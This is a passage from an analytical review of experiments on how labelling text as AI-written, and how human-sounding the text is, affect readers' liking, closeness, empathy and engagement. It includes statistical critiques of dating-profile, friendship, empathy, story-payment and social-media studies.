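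Evidence about literary genre is no clearer. In an experiment with 325 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label reduced *narrative transportation*, the feeling of being absorbed in a story's world, for a piece of contemporary fiction. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early version of the work by Raj and colleagues, reported a penalty for emotionally evocative poems but no meaningful effect for short stories. Their later and larger experiments found a penalty for stories too. Genre may matter more for the effect of the real source. Festor and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which readers found human-written stories more empathic than a model's, whoever they thought had written them, whereas the result for advice was the reverse.

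### Were the human texts good enough?

A model can beat human writers in an experiment because the researchers chose weak writers, and this is a serious concern for the advice study. The human advice came from participants in an online experiment, and Festor and colleagues selected the pieces that sounded most human, not the most helpful. A counsellor or a thoughtful friend might well have scored above 3.46. The source effect of 0.59 points is therefore GPT-4's advantage over this group of people.

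The objection does not apply to the label effect, which compares ratings of identical text.

Using stronger human writers doesn't always make readers prefer the human text. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on a blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked readers to rate them without knowing which was which. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI's stories and could not reliably tell them apart. The test was informal and used volunteers, and 350 words gives a novelist little room to develop a character or a plot. Still, the result, like those of the poetry experiments, is some evidence against the claim that readers prefer AI text only when the human writers are amateurs.

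In the comparison described earlier, readers trained in creative writing preferred human authors, while others more often chose the AI. AI and human writers may offer readers different things. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 AI-generated stories. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, these tended to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-track plots, while human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and more complicated timelines. Someone reading one short story in a paid survey may welcome a clear plot and an obvious theme, while a trained reader may find both tedious.

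Because most people are not trained readers, ordinary participants' preferences are the right evidence for what a general audience will like, but poor evidence that a model writes better by the standards of people who study fiction. It is less clear whether literary training would change the disclosure penalty. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by demographics or familiarity with AI tools, but neither is a measure of literary expertise.

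Ratings may also overstate how much a label affects what readers do. In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), an AI label lowered people's assessment of a story but not how much they were willing to pay or work to finish reading it.

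## The dating-profile experiment on human-likeness and closeness

In a dating-profile experiment, Szczuka and colleagues reported a gap between opinion and engagement similar to the one Abel and Johnson reported. People who thought their match was an AI rated its answers as less human but did not feel significantly less close to it. The researchers concluded that the label mattered little and that "perceived quality and human-likeness of responses shaped reactions."

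Of all the studies, this one makes the most direct claim that human-likeness matters more than the source. Its data fit that claim, but they fit equally well with an AI label slightly lowering closeness, much as it lowers ratings of stories and advice.

The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Human-Machine Communication* a year later, as *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026). Both abstracts give the same number of participants and the same main result. The preprint's abstract reported that the "perceived source" had no significant impact, and the journal version corrects this to the "source label", which is what the researchers varied. The detailed figures below are from the preprint.

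### A match written by ChatGPT

In June 2023 the researchers recruited 543 people in Germany and Canada through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and told them the study was testing a new matchmaking algorithm. Participants described themselves and the kind of partner they wanted, then wrote their own answers to ten personal questions. The questions came from a task, published by Aron and colleagues in 1997, that is meant to make two strangers feel close by having them talk about themselves.

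The researchers then told participants, at random, that the algorithm had matched them with either a human partner or an AI partner. Participants read the match's answers to the same ten questions, presented as an existing profile like one on a dating app, and rated how appealing each answer was. ChatGPT 3.5 had written all the answers in advance, so they could not refer to anything the participant had written. Participants did not chat with the match.

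After reading, participants chose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the match, on the seven-step scale described earlier. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their interest in friendship, love, a sexual encounter and intimate interaction with the match. The average of these four ratings is the measure of intimate interest. Four items from the Godspeed questionnaires measured human-likeness.

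The "perceived quality" in the abstract appears to be the average appeal of the ten answers, which is a measure of liking. The study did not measure quality separately.

### What the researchers found

The final analysis covered 307 people, aged 19 to 79. Szczuka and colleagues first tested whether age, loneliness, attitude to AI and liking of the answers predicted closeness and intimate interest. Together these explained 52 percent of the variance (the extent to which people's scores differed) in closeness and 47 percent in intimate interest. Liking was the only significant predictor of either. Each extra point of liking was associated with 0.995 extra points of closeness.

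They then compared the two labels while adjusting for liking, and found no significant difference in closeness (p = .736) or intimate interest (p = .781). If the label had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three quarters of the time. The label's effect also did not differ significantly between men and women or between Germans and Canadians. The researchers had predicted that men would feel closer than women to both kinds of match. They rejected this prediction because the label affected both sexes similarly, but that could be true even if men felt closer than women to every match.

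The last analysis covered only people matched with an "AI". Loneliness, attitude to AI and the four human-likeness items together explained 39 percent of the variance in how much these people liked the answers. People who rated the match as more natural, more conscious or more lifelike liked the answers more. The item from machinelike to humanlike did not improve the prediction beyond the other three.

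The averages under each label show a consistent pattern. The last column gives Cohen's d.

| Measure | Human label | AI label | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 3.61 | 2.96 | 0.55 |
| Humanlike | 3.31 | 2.82 | 0.38 |
| Natural | 3.10 | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| Lifelike | 3.16 | 2.73 | 0.31 |
| Liking of the answers | 5.39 | 5.09 | 0.27 |
| Closeness | 4.11 | 3.85 | 0.16 |
| Intimate interest | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0.16 |

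Every average is lower under the AI label, although the text was the same.

### Why adjusting for liking can remove a real effect

Researchers often adjust for variables such as age, which explain some of the variation in the outcome and so make a real effect easier to see. A label can't change a participant's age, but it could have lowered their liking, because they rated the answers after learning what their match was. Lower liking could then have made them feel less close. In that case, liking would be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. A study of whether smoking shortens lives would have the same problem if it only compared smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

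In an invented example, readers' closeness depends only on how much they like a profile, and each point of liking adds 0.8 points of closeness. If an AI label lowers liking by 0.3 points, it lowers closeness by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points.

| Liking | Closeness | People with the human label | People with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 50 | 30 |

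Average liking is 5.3 under the human label and 5.0 under the AI label. Average closeness is 4.24 under the human label and 4.00 under the AI label, so the AI label lowers closeness by 0.24 points. But people who like the profile equally feel equally close to the match, whichever label they saw, so the difference is zero after adjusting for liking by comparing people within each row.

The label's total effect on closeness is 0.24 points, and its *direct effect*, meaning any effect not through liking, is zero. Someone who wants to know whether telling daters about an AI will change how close they feel needs the total effect.

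The published averages from the real experiment are very similar to the invented ones. Liking was 0.30 points lower under the AI label, and each additional point of liking was associated with 0.995 more points of closeness, so the expected gap in closeness is 0.30 points. The actual gap was 0.26. The remaining difference is only 0.04 points, in the AI's favour, which explains the p-value of .736. For intimate interest, the same calculation gives an expected gap of about 0.19 points, and the actual gap was 0.17.

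Adjusting for a mediator such as liking can also distort the estimate of the direct effect. Two people might both give the answers 6 points, one under each label. If the AI label usually lowers liking, the person who gave 6 points despite it is probably easier to please, and such people may report more closeness to anyone. At every level of liking, the AI group would then contain more of these people than the human group. This would slightly inflate the AI group's closeness ratings and could hide a small direct penalty from the AI label.

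### The comparison without adjustment

A simple comparison of the averages avoids this problem, but it doesn't settle whether the label matters. The gap in liking is statistically significant (p ≈ .02), but the gaps in closeness and intimate interest are not (p ≈ .16 for each). For closeness, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.10 points in the AI's favour to 0.62 points in the human's. The label may therefore have had no effect on closeness, or quite a large one given that it was a single sentence about who the match was.

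The liking gap (d = 0.27) is easier to interpret because Raj and colleagues found nearly the same gap for creative writing (0.24), as did Festor and colleagues for relationship advice (0.26). If the disclosure penalty on liking is real here too, and liking affects closeness, the label should lower closeness slightly, but this experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, varied both the actual source and the label in online exchanges with replies prepared in advance, and found that an AI label reduced closeness.

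Szczuka and colleagues planned for 347 participants, enough to detect a d of roughly 0.4 almost every time, but the usual disclosure penalty is a good deal smaller. For an effect of 0.24, a simple comparison of the 136 people with a human match and the 171 with an AI match would reach significance only about 55 percent of the time. The figure would have been about 80 percent if all 543 recruits had taken in the label and stayed in the analysis.

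### People who misidentified their match

Most of the shortfall came from the 192 people the researchers removed for misidentifying the match, 101 in Germany and 91 in Canada. Removing them makes sense because a label can't affect people who never noticed it, and keeping them would have made the label's average effect look smaller. The researchers suggest that some participants may have struggled to imagine what an AI partner was.

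The removals create a different problem if some of these people had noticed the label but stopped believing it. Someone with a "human" match might have found the answers so artificial that they decided the match was an AI, and removing them takes a low rating of human-likeness out of the human group. Someone with an "AI" match might have found the answers so natural that they decided a person wrote them, and removing them takes a high rating out of the AI group. Both removals widen the gap in ratings between the two groups.

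Removing participants who doubt the label can create the gap even when the label has no effect. Suppose 100 people read the profile under each label, and in each group half rate its human-likeness 4 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3. In the human group, 20 of the low raters decide that their match is an AI, and the researchers remove them. The remaining 80 people average 3.25. In the AI group, 20 of the high raters decide that their match is human and are removed, and the remaining 80 average 2.75. This 0.5-point difference comes entirely from the removals. The differences observed in the experiment were between 0.43 and 0.65 points on the four human-likeness items.

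This may have happened. If the researchers assigned about equal numbers to each label, they lost half of the human group and a little over a third of the AI group, as we would expect if some people judged the match by the text and the text sounded like ChatGPT. These losses are unlikely to explain all of the results, because much larger experiments found a similar penalty on liking. But they make the AI label's effect on human-likeness less certain than the reported significance tests suggest.

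The researchers could check this by analysing everyone according to the label they were assigned, including those who got the label wrong. This would underestimate the effect of a label that people notice but keep the two groups comparable.

Some of the preprint's counts also disagree. Removing 192 people from 543 leaves 351, but the analysis is missing a further 44. The researchers mention several attention checks, which may have excluded these people. The degrees of freedom in the AI group's analysis correspond to 176 people, but the table of averages lists 171. Two of the p-values for the human-likeness items also seem to be swapped. None of this affects the conclusions, since all four items differ significantly either way.

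### Whether human-likeness did better than the label

Szczuka and colleagues never put human-likeness and the label into the same analysis. Their comparison of labels did not include human-likeness ratings, and their analysis of human-likeness covered only the AI group, where everyone had the same label. The human-likeness analysis also predicted liking, not closeness. The conclusion that human-likeness shaped closeness therefore combines two separate findings: human-likeness goes with liking among people with an AI match, and liking goes with closeness among all participants. This is a reasonable guess about how the impressions are connected, but it doesn't test whether human-likeness or the label is the stronger predictor.

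The experiment also could not test whether the actual source affected closeness, because ChatGPT wrote every answer. Szczuka and colleagues say that their results cast doubt on the idea that humans are the "gold standard" for intimate interactions. To support that claim, the experiment would have needed some profiles written by people. Profiles by real daters might have made participants feel much closer, or less close, than ChatGPT's did.

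It would also be unfair to compare the 39 percent of variance that the ratings explained with the tiny share that the label explained. The label has only two values, so it can't account for the large differences among people within each group. With two equal groups, even a large effect of d = 0.8 explains only about 14 percent of the variance, and explaining 39 percent would take d = 1.6. Ratings have an advantage as predictors because they can reflect all the ways readers' experiences differ.

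A halo effect also helps the human-likeness ratings predict liking. Someone charmed by a profile may call it natural, conscious and lifelike for that reason alone. "Fake" is an insult on a dating site, where it can mean that a person is insincere or doesn't exist, so a rating between fake and natural is partly a rating of how much the rater trusts and likes the match. The statistical model treats human-likeness as the predictor and liking as the outcome, but the correlations would be the same if liking came first.

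The result for the "humanlike" item is the strangest, because the item that names human-likeness directly should predict liking well if perceived human-likeness is what makes people like a profile. The reason may be that the four items overlap. The model estimates what each item adds when the other three are held constant, and "humanlike" may add little beyond the ratings of how natural and lifelike the match is. It could still correlate strongly with liking on its own.

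Another possibility is that participants understood this item differently from the other items. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, used responses from 373 people to separate several dimensions of a chatbot's human-likeness, including its capacity to feel, its ability to communicate and its warmth. They recommend combining such indirect measures with direct questions about human-likeness, because direct questions also draw on people's judgment of what kind of thing they are dealing with. Participants who knew that their match was an AI may have answered "machinelike" simply because an AI is a machine, however much they enjoyed its answers. If so, the item was partly another check on whether they remembered the label.

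### The researchers' interpretation

Szczuka and colleagues argue that with text, people may pay more attention to the communication itself than to who is communicating. They note that earlier studies of intimacy with machines, which did find differences between human and artificial partners, mostly used robots or other visible bodies in sexual or flirtatious settings. A written profile has no body for readers to react to. They also compare reading a profile to reading fiction, where people can enjoy a character they know is invented.

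All 171 people in the AI group correctly reported that their match was an AI, yet their average ratings were 3.85 out of 7 for closeness and 3.00 out of 5 for intimate interest. These scores may be inflated, because people avoid the lowest options on the closeness scale and these participants had signed up for a dating study. But the AI label clearly did not stop people from responding socially. This fits the weaker version of the theory that computers are social actors, in which people respond socially to machines but may respond more strongly to each other.

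Neither loneliness nor attitude to AI predicted closeness, which also counts against the idea that people only respond this way if they are lonely or enthusiastic about AI. The analysis adjusted for liking, which could have caused the same problem as in the comparison of labels. But liking was almost completely unrelated to both traits, so adjusting for it removed very little.

There was almost no gap in closeness between people who liked the answers equally. A gap would have appeared if people had enjoyed an AI's answers as much as a human's but refused to feel close to a machine. The estimate of this direct effect is uncertain by about a quarter of a point in either direction, so a large gap is unlikely, at least among people who had agreed to try a matchmaking algorithm.

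The researchers find it "paradoxical" that people rated the AI match as less human but did not feel less close to it. In their explanation, human-likeness increases liking and liking increases closeness, so a label that lowers human-likeness should also lower closeness unless it has an opposite effect that cancels this out.

By a rough calculation, that effect would be about 0.18 standard deviations, close to the observed gap in closeness of 0.16. The label lowered the human-likeness items by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. In the AI group, the predictors together had a correlation of about 0.62 with liking (the square root of 0.39), and liking predicted closeness with a standardised slope of 0.72. Multiplying the three gives 0.4 × 0.62 × 0.72 ≈ 0.18. The near match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the correlations are causal and that human-likeness accounts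 for nearly all of the 39 percent. But the calculation does show that there may be no paradox to explain, since an effect of 0.18 would reach significance only about a third of the time in a simple comparison of groups this size.

### A design that could compare the two

To compare the effects of the actual source, the label and the human-likeness of the wording fairly, an experiment would need to vary all three and measure the same outcome. Researchers could collect fifty profiles written by people and fifty written by a model, then edit each into two versions with the same content, one that sounds like a particular person talking and one that is stiff and impersonal. They would tell some readers of each version that a person wrote it and others that an AI did.

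Such editing can also change a profile's quality, so a separate group of readers should rate the quality of every version, and the researchers should keep only pairs with similar ratings. Even then, "more human" will include several qualities. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports that both warmth and competence in a model's replies increased closeness, and an editor who adds one may add the other.

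Another group should rate how human each version seems, and researchers could use the group's average rating to predict how close other people feel to the same profile. One reader's good mood then couldn't raise both ratings, which would remove most of the halo effect. Festor and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they reused advice that earlier readers had rated.

The ratings should include several aspects of human-likeness. When *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked 1,100 chatbot users what had made it seem human or not, they mentioned conversation flow and perspective-taking more than consciousness or a soul. In the dating experiment, the label changed the consciousness rating most. Software can't yet replace readers in rating human-likeness. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* describes a pilot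 study of three chatbots in which an automated human-likeness score did not agree well with people's ratings.

The main analysis should compare all participants by the label they were assigned, without adjusting for liking. A later analysis of how the effects arise can include liking. Repeating the label on every page would reduce how many people miss it, as it did for Festor and colleagues. The researchers should also ask readers who they think wrote the profile, because a label that half of them disbelieve is a poor test of belief. They would need about 540 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17.

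Measures of engagement should include behavior. After reading, participants could choose whether to write to the match, and the researchers could record how many wrote and how much. Participants would have to believe that someone or something might answer.

"Predicts better" could mean two things. It could mean that a model using human-likeness ratings forecasts engagement more accurately, for new readers and new profiles, than a model using the source or label. It could also mean that rewriting a profile changes engagement more than relabelling it does. This second, causal comparison depends on how heavily researchers rewrite the profile, because an extreme enough rewrite would probably outweigh any label. The stiff and human-sounding versions should therefore differ about as much as real dating profiles do.

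If the claim is right, human-sounding profiles should get more replies under both labels, and the label should make less difference than the wording. If readers mainly care whether there is a person to meet, the label should matter more, even for profiles they find equally human. The wording might also help only when readers think a person wrote the profile. In that case, which predictor is stronger would depend on what readers believed about the source.

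## Closeness, effort and spending when source or label is varied

Unlike the dating-profile experiment, the study by Kleinert and colleagues varied both the actual source and the label. The researchers measured how close participants felt to a partner and how much they wrote to that partner, which takes more effort than ticking a rating.

### Eight questions with a stranger

The 492 participants were students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. Each took part in a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, the task from which the dating experiment took its questions. For each question, they gave their own answer and then read their partner's. After three warm-up questions about name and age, home and studies, some participants got eight small-talk questions and others got eight "deep-talk" questions on topics such as their most treasured memory.

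The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance. Some came from three men and three women among the students they had questioned in a laboratory. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google model, which they had told to invent six typical students and answer as each of them, without asking it to be warm or open. A virtual waiting room and random pauses made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants rated closeness on a nine-step version of the overlapping circles.

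In the first study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was a person.

| Average closeness | Small talk | Deep talk |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the answers | 4.33 | 3.85 |
| PaLM 2 wrote the answers | 3.82 | 4.48 |

In deep talk, PaLM 2's answers created more closeness than people's answers (d ≈ 0.36, p = .028), though Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people's answers would have an advantage overall and the largest one in deep talk. People's answers scored higher in small talk, but that difference could be chance (p = .091). The source's effect depended on the kind of conversation (p = .005) and was close to zero when averaged over both kinds.

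The second study covered only deep talk. It reused the 164 deep-talk participants from the first study and added 170 new ones. The researchers told the new participants that their partner was an AI, though about half of them received answers from a person. The AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 (d ≈ 0.24, p = .028). Closeness averaged 4.11 with PaLM 2's answers and 3.77 with people's, but this difference was not significant (d ≈ 0.18, p = .082).

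The averages for the two groups with an AI label can be worked out approximately from the published figures.

| Average closeness | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 wrote the answers | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| People wrote the answers | 3.85 | 3.70 |

The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the interaction between source and label was not significant (p = .155), so the AI label may have lowered scores equally for both sources. In the table, PaLM 2's answers scored 0.74 points lower when labelled as AI, and people's answers scored 0.15 points lower. If this difference is real, one possible reason is that an AI's treasured memory is made up, so a reader who knows that learns nothing about anybody from it.

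When the labels were accurate, the scores for PaLM 2 and people were nearly equal, at 3.74 and 3.85, perhaps because the AI label offset the advantage of the model's better text.

Closeness rose under both labels between the warm-up and the end, by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human one. The final gap between the labels was 0.45 points, so roughly 0.27 of it must have existed before the first deep-talk question. Much of the label's effect therefore seems to be that people under the AI label felt less close at the start.

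### Self-disclosure and shorter replies

Kleinert and colleagues think PaLM 2 did well in deep talk because its answers contained more self-disclosure. They measured self-disclosure with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. PaLM 2's answers scored 38.0 and people's scored 32.3, although the two were about equally long. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher (r = .24), and they disclosed slightly more about themselves when PaLM 2 had written the answers.

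The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis was exploratory and compared only six sets of answers from each source. Whether a person or PaLM 2 had written the answers explained about two thirds of the variation in the partners' scores, so any other consistent difference between the two, such as clearer writing, would also have correlated with closeness. Counting words is also a crude measure of openness, because "I love my friends" scores highly but reveals little.

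The label also affected effort. Participants wrote 8 percent less to a partner labelled AI than to one labelled human, an average of 182 words compared with 198 (d ≈ 0.25, p = .022). In the first study, where everyone expected a person, participants wrote an average of 198 words to PaLM 2 and 199 to people. Their beliefs about the partner seem to have affected effort more than the text they read.

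People who wrote more felt closer (r = .26), and Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label lowered closeness by making people less motivated. Multiplying the label's effect on how much people wrote by this correlation gives 0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, a little over a quarter of the label's effect on closeness. The true share would be smaller if some people wrote more because they already felt close. This analysis was also exploratory.

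Because the answers were prepared in advance, no partner could ask a follow-up question or respond to anything a participant had said. The study therefore left out much of how people become friends and much of what a chatbot can do. To keep the study about friendship, the researchers recruited only heterosexual students and always paired them with partners of their own gender, so the results may not carry over to dating. The researchers asked the human partners for short, spontaneous answers, not to try to make a friend, and six students are a very small sample of what people can write.

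### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). The label naming the source was sometimes false. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard, better understood and more connected to the responder, but an AI label made them feel less heard. Yin and colleagues say the AI's replies offered emotional support and avoided too many practical suggestions.

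*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by a person and an AI when the labels were true. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues found the same near-tie. Since Yin and colleagues found clear effects of both text and label, it is more believable that the two effects cancelled out in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment.

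*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote all the replies to people's accounts of emotional situations, and the researchers attributed each reply to either a person or an AI. Participants found replies attributed to a person more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones after receiving them.

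*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label mattered little when the reply mainly showed understanding, but mattered more when the reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Festor and colleagues found a similar difference between understanding and shared feelings in relationship advice.

Newer models have not clearly reduced the penalty for an AI label. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Dora Zhao, 2025) repeated the first of the nine studies with 272 people, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants rated the empathy of replies at an average of 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. The effect was larger than in the original study (d = 0.47 versus 0.34), but the sample was too small to show that the penalty has grown.

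Suspecting that an AI was involved may have a similar effect to seeing an AI label. Rubin and colleagues found that people who thought an AI had helped with a reply presented as human judged it less empathic. As with the trainee teachers' guesses, though, a disappointing reply might have caused the suspicion. In a much smaller sample, Zhao found no reliable sign that suspicion made a difference.

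### Waiting for a person

In most of these experiments, people reacted to a text after reading it. A reader who must choose a source before reading has only the label to base the choice on.

*The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the work by Rubin and colleagues, describes two studies in which participants chose between getting an AI's reply immediately and waiting for a person. In one study the person would reply, while in the other the person would only read about the participant's experience. People were willing to wait about equally long in both, and some said they would wait up to two years. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that many of those who waited expected a person to understand them better, care more or make them less lonely. Those who picked the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious.

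Someone who will wait as long for a person to read their words as for a reply wants another person to know what happened to them, rather than better wording. A model cannot provide that, however human its text sounds. The two-year answers are surely statements of intent, though, and people can say they would wait without having to do it.

Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine distressing or happy events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. After each one, participants chose a reply from a deck labeled "HUMAN" or one labeled "AI", and the labels were accurate. Across three experiments with 543 people, they chose the human deck in 57, 58 and 62 percent of trials. Yet they rated the replies they received from the AI deck higher than those from the human deck.

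The AI's advantage was between 0.8 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 points in the third, which used highly rated human replies and some by trained crisis responders. Participants also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort.

The preference for people was mild. Participants gave up nothing by choosing either deck, the events were imaginary, and some participants probably tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figures towards 50 percent. Still, participants did not choose the AI more than half the time, despite having a better experience with its replies.

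### Paying to finish a story

Kleinert and colleagues also tried to measure trust with real money, in a game where participants could transfer some to their partner. Almost half transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

Abel and Johnson had more success with a short story. They told 654 American adults about the author Jason Brown and gave them a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half were told that ChatGPT wrote it, and the rest assumed that Brown did. The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel and wonders about using AI. The researchers cut the story off halfway and asked participants what the ending was worth to them.

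Participants stated the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and the longest they would spend copying out text, up to six minutes. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount, rather than their own offer, and read on. Under these rules, participants did best by stating their true limit. If a reader values the ending at 20 cents, offering 10 means missing it when the price is 15, and offering 30 could mean paying 25.

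| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | 2.30 minutes |
| Time spent on the first half | 162 seconds | 158 seconds |
| Remembered a detail of the story | 86% | 80% |

Only the difference in memory was significant, and it suggests that some people read the AI-labelled story less carefully. The label lowered an overall index of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations. Ratings of the story's authenticity and of whether it deserved publication each fell by about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

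Readers' opinions could easily differ from their behaviour here. They were asked whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether a top literary journal should publish the story, and they may think the author's identity matters to both. Their offer depended on how much they wanted to know what the professor would do. A low rating also lets readers object to AI writing without giving anything up, whereas a low offer may mean they miss the ending.

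The contrast was clearest among the 37 percent who said they would have paid more for human writing. The AI label lowered their scores on the quality index by about 0.5 standard deviations but made no detectable difference to their offers. In *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, Abel and Johnson (2025) conclude that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are."

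The experiment was too small to establish that. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If that link is causal, a label that lowers ratings by 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by 0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents. The observed drop was 0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents either way, so the offers are compatible with both no effect and a drop of 1.3 cents. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take roughly 2,400 people per label, and Abel and Johnson had about 330. Their results make a large effect unlikely, however.

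By the halfway point, participants had also already met the professor and might have wanted to read the ending whoever wrote it. A label might deter more people from starting a story than from finishing one. The plot may also have made the AI version more appealing, because a story by ChatGPT about a writer tempted by AI is somewhat novel. However, fewer than 1 percent of participants said they would pay extra out of curiosity about AI.

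### Posts on real platforms

Field data on labels come mainly from social media and mostly concern images and video. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and one by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which analysed TikTok posts. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a blog post by the agency Sherlock Communications, puts the drop at 7 to 8 percent fewer likes than on comparable posts without a disclosure.

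Creators who disclose AI use may differ from those who don't, and so may their videos. But the researchers' eight experiments also supported the conclusion that disclosure reduces engagement. In an experiment with Instagram profiles, Seeger and colleagues also found that identical content got less engagement when it carried an AI label. The drop was smaller for content labelled as only enhanced by AI, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

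The best evidence on undisclosed text comes from Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They used detection software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5 percent more reactions and comments.

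Ten features of the posts accounted for 92 percent of this association. Length was the most important, and a post twice as long as the same author's other posts received 24 percent more engagement. Posts with higher AI scores also contained fewer links, and posts with links received less engagement. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for these features, the AI score no longer predicted total engagement, though posts with higher scores still received slightly more comments. One would expect this if an undisclosed source affects readers only through the text.

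The data can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. LinkedIn users may get AI help with the posts they care about most, and reactions depend partly on how many people LinkedIn shows a post to. The detection scores are also rough, averaging 0.39 for posts from before ChatGPT's release and only 0.50 for recent ones. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether readers suspected AI or how human the posts seemed, so the study provides no direct evidence about perceived human-likeness.

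### When a label reduces engagement

| Setting | Measure | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a partner | Closeness | Lower (d ≈ 0.24) |
| Getting to know a partner | Length of replies | 8% shorter |
| Emotional support | Empathy felt in the reply | Lower (d = 0.34 and 0.47) |
| A half-read story | Money and work offered for the ending | No detectable change |
| TikTok posts | Likes | 7–8% fewer |
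| News headlines | Willingness to share | Lower |
| Text about a policy | Interest in the policy | Lower |
| Text about a policy | Support for the policy | No detectable change |

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), the 4,976 participants were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The policy results come from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a UK survey experiment. Some experiments with social media posts found no clear effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes two of them. In one, adding a label did not significantly change reported engagement. In the other, labels stating only that AI had made a post had little effect on intentions to engage.

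Labels may matter more when engagement means communicating with someone. People write a long reply or a painful confession partly for the person who will read it, so there is less point in writing one to a machine. A reader who wants to know how a story ends needs only the text. Likes and shares differ from both because other people can see them. Someone might enjoy an AI-labelled post but not want to be seen recommending it. Abel and Johnson's participants, by contrast, made their offers in private.

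The experiments don't yet show that the settings differ, though these explanations are plausible. The drop in reply length that Kleinert and colleagues found could be from about 0.04 to 0.47 standard deviations, and Abel and Johnson's results rule out a drop in offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations. A true drop of 0.1 in both settings would fit both experiments, even though only one reported a significant effect.

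## What happens when replies are made more or less human-like

In the labelling experiments, researchers kept the text the same and changed what readers knew about its author. Chatbot users already know that a model is replying, but developers can choose how human it sounds. In the dating-profile experiment, people who found an AI match more lifelike also liked its answers more, but they had all read the same answers. Other researchers have compared replies that differ in tone.

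### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, introduced HumT, a score for human-like tone. It uses GPT-2, which can estimate how probable any string of words is. HumT compares the probability of a text after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

HumT = ln [ (P(He said + text) + P(She said + text)) / P(It said + text) ]

Here P is the probability from GPT-2 and ln is the natural logarithm. These invented probabilities, in millionths, show how the score works:

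| Text | After "He said" | After "She said" | After "It said" | Ratio | HumT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | 40 | 50 | 30 | 90 / 30 = 3 | 1.10 |
| A line of code | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | −0.69 |

A greeting has a positive HumT score because it is more typical of a person, while code has a negative score because it is more typical of an impersonal source. Average scores for real chatbot replies are much closer to zero, mostly between 0 and 0.15. The formula adds up two human openings but has only one impersonal one, so zero isn't an exact border between human-like and impersonal text, and the scores are most useful for comparisons. HumT also covers only the first 300 characters of a reply, so opening pleasantries count for a lot.

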